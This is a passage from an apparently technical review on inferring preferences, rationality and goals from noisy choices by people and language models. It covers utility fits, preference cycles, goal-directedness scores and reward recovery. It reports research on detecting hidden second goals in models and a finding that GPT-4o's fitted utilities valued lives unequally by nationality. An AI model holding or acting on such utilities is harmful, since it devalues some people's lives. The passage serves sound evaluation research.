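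Once β depends on the pick, the formula no longer describes how raters choose. In the calculation above, it gives the correct pick a probability of 92% and the biased pick 47%, which add up to 139%. β is now a weight for how much the judge trusts each pick, based on which answer the judge thinks a clear-headed person would choose. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is safe for questions with a provably right answer but less safe for preferences about length, because a beginner may want the longer explanation. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) divides β further and gives each feature its own value in each comparison.

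### Raters who disagree with one another

A single reward function also cannot represent differences between raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one by a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer the tactful one by the same amount. Each rater is fairly consistent, but together they pick the blunt answer 58% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices would give the blunt answer a reward advantage of 0.31, a preference that none of the raters has. Developers could detect these differences by showing the same pair to the same rater twice. These raters would repeat their pick 79% of the time, compared with 51% if they all shared the fitted preference.

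Human answers to the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, contain differences of this kind. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted them with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. In this mixture, each choice follows one of up to five rankings, drawn at random, except for an occasional choice made at random. The fit produced three rankings of whom to spare. The main one, which accounts for 59% of the choices, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, which accounts for 26%, places doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% follow a ranking with no clear relation to the main one.

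These are shares of choices rather than of people, so the same pattern could come from three kinds of person or from people who apply different rules on different occasions. Only the first explanation would justify a separate reward function for each group. Decisions about runaway cars are also very different from comparisons of chatbot answers. They show that averaging can hide a large minority view, but not how often this happens in training data.

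### A subject with known randomness

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, or logit, for every possible token, divides the logits by the sampling temperature τ, which the user can often set, and draws a token at random from the softmax of the results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that this is exactly McFadden's model, with the logit as the known part of an option's value. McFadden had to assume the distribution of the noise, but here a random number generator produces it. With open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can read the logits directly instead of inferring the strength of a preference from how often the model departs from it.

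Any policy that gives every action some probability can be written as a softmax, so the softmax formula does not show that logits measure what a model values. Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit is the option's value multiplied by an unknown constant κ, plus a term shared by all the options. The rationality coefficient is then κ/τ, and the user knows only the temperature τ. The formula also describes a choice only if the answer is a single token. When a model reasons at length before answering, most of the randomness enters during the reasoning, and the final answer is then almost certain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ignored the final probabilities and estimated a model's policy by running it repeatedly.

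Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, ranked the others consistently, and were all risk-averse. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change its apparent value, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. A softmax over fixed logits cannot produce that last effect, but adding an option changes the prompt, from which the model computes every logit. The order of a model's preferences was therefore more stable than their strength, and a Boltzmann observer infers that strength from the noise.

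Language models also answer on other people's behalf, based on a description of what someone likes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether such answers fit a single utility measured in dollars. Answers that passed this test would be coherent but could still misrepresent the person.

Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question a hundred times, with the options in either order and in several wordings, without remembering earlier attempts. This makes the draws independent, but averaging them removes only sampling noise, because a mistake stored in the model recurs in every run. When Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B which of two American cities was larger, their mixture model placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in the rankings that accounted for 41% of the choices and 41st in the main ranking.

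### What a utility fit counts as noise

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which replaces Gumbel noise with normally distributed noise:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² is the variance of its noise, which can differ between outcomes. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest models had preference cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. GPT-4o's utilities had the disturbing implication that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

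The noise term here stands for everything that makes a model's answers vary between runs. For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, with the options in both orders, and pooled the answers. They then varied the language, spelling, wording, option labels and temperature in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that the average utilities were highly correlated across these changes. These checks support the ranking more than the noise term. If sampling were the only source of noise, halving the temperature would double the log-odds of every one-token choice. A correlation between utilities cannot test this, because it stays the same when all the utilities are multiplied by the same positive factor.

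Pooling a model's answers across both orders of the options can hide the effect of order. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A", the first option. They note that pooling the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split and greatly improves the fit.

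A fixed bias toward the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. The model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 55%, which treats the systematic bias as noise and implies a preference of only 0.2, a fifth of its true size. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders, 4 and −2, recovers the correct value of 1. The Thurstonian model's better fit after pooling does not show which explanation is right, because the model has no term for position and would fit better in either case.

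Chawla and colleagues tested whether apparent noise in language models' choices could hide a second goal. If a model's choices all come from one ranking with identically distributed noise, and it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, then it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, people in the path of a car, city populations and the half-lives of atoms in four separate tasks. The models broke this rule more often than chance allows in nearly every case, and they still did so when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

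This test does not rule out Mazeika and colleagues' model as a whole, although Chawla and colleagues group it with the models they reject. The model can break the rule without a second ranking if the noise differs between outcomes. For example, if A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, the model picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C almost always, and A over C only 75% of the time. But it can never produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because it always picks the outcome with the higher average more than half the time.

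The mixture of rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did, mainly for the moral choices and the half-lives. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices required only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required nearly five, a number at which the method had struggled to recover the truth in artificial data. Extra rankings do not necessarily represent extra goals, as the example of Denver shows. Chawla and colleagues also say that they cannot distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across comparisons, and that nobody has yet checked the rankings against the models' internals.

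### Choices that do not carry over to work

Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) repeated the Thurstonian fits on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. This accuracy depends only on which option a model picks more often, so it need not conflict with Chawla and colleagues' result. If 60% of answers came from one ranking and 40% from its exact reverse, the first ranking would still predict every majority choice.

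Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities worked as goals. They asked each model for an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Blinded judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, plus or minus about 2.5 points. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

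When the prompt explicitly appealed for effort, the models' writing won 76.8% of comparisons against their writing under the ordinary prompt, so they could have written better. Attaching success to a harmful cause lowered the win rate to 40.5%, so the models did not simply ignore the consequences. An observer would infer strong preferences from the models' choices alone but almost none from their work alone.

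Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link in free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But that task still involves choosing between outcomes, while Zhou and Ackerman's requires effort. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. A noise term fitted to forced choices cannot settle the matter, because it measures only how consistently a model answers that kind of question.

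### Using β to measure goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make the noise level part of the answer. They take a proposed goal, find the β at which the maximum causal entropy model best predicts the agent, and measure how much better this prediction is than a uniform guess:

score = max over β of the average of [ log P(action | goal, β) − log P(action | uniform choice) ]

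In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. This mouse scores 0.19, while a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

A second goal would lower the score just as noise does. Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese unless a cat is sitting beside it, which happens on 20% of trials. An observer who records only the cheese gets a score of 0.19, which suggests that the mouse is rather aimless, while one who also records the cat gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that a low score may mean only that the observer did not measure the right thing. They also see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes, because any agent that always acts in the same way appears perfectly goal-directed if its own actions count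 as the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the method on programmed agents in a small gridworld with a cliff. As the agents' moves became more random, the score fell towards zero. The score for the true goal also fell when they widened the goal area, although the agents still behaved optimally. The agents always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a reward for that part alone predicted their moves better than the true reward did, and a good fit at a high β picked out a goal that was too narrow.

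Arghal and colleagues' 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B shows how this problem could arise with a language model. They asked it to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, so no single β would describe it. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference, which rules out a simple bias towards one direction. They then added a key but no door for it to open. The model still made the best move 97% of the time, but 75% of its other moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it collected the key in 67% of runs.

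A softmax fitted to these runs would have a high β and would treat the detours as rare random errors. Some moves towards the key would happen by chance, and we can't tell how strong the attraction is without knowing how many. The attraction could be a weak second goal, or a habit learned from text in which keys usually matter. Moving the key and rerunning the model would show whether the errors follow it. Distinguishing a goal from a habit would take a further test, such as adding a penalty for collecting the key.

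### Models trained towards a known goal

Researchers can also give a language model a goal by training it, then check the inferred reward function against the real one. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models to avoid toxic language and then tried to recover the reward from their outputs. Their method has no noise term. It looks for a reward function that scores the trained model's answers above the original model's by a clear margin, and it penalises a pair more heavily if the reward function scores it in the wrong order. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

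The result is less impressive than it sounds because the method received non-toxic outputs as good examples and toxic ones as bad examples, so it only had to learn what distinguished two groups already sorted by the right criterion. It could have missed a second training goal, such as brevity, and the reward it inferred could have included any other feature that differed between the groups. Repeated passes of training also produced different reward functions that did about equally well, some mainly punishing toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the candidates, but an auditor needs to identify the reward the model was trained on.

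In a cleaner test in 2026, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model separately for each of several target levels of risk aversion and found that its investment choices closely matched the targets. They used the same utility formula in training and analysis, so the match shows that the estimate of risk aversion is accurate when the behavioural model is right. A harder test would also train the model to pursue a second goal, or to favour the first option listed, and leave that out of the analysis.
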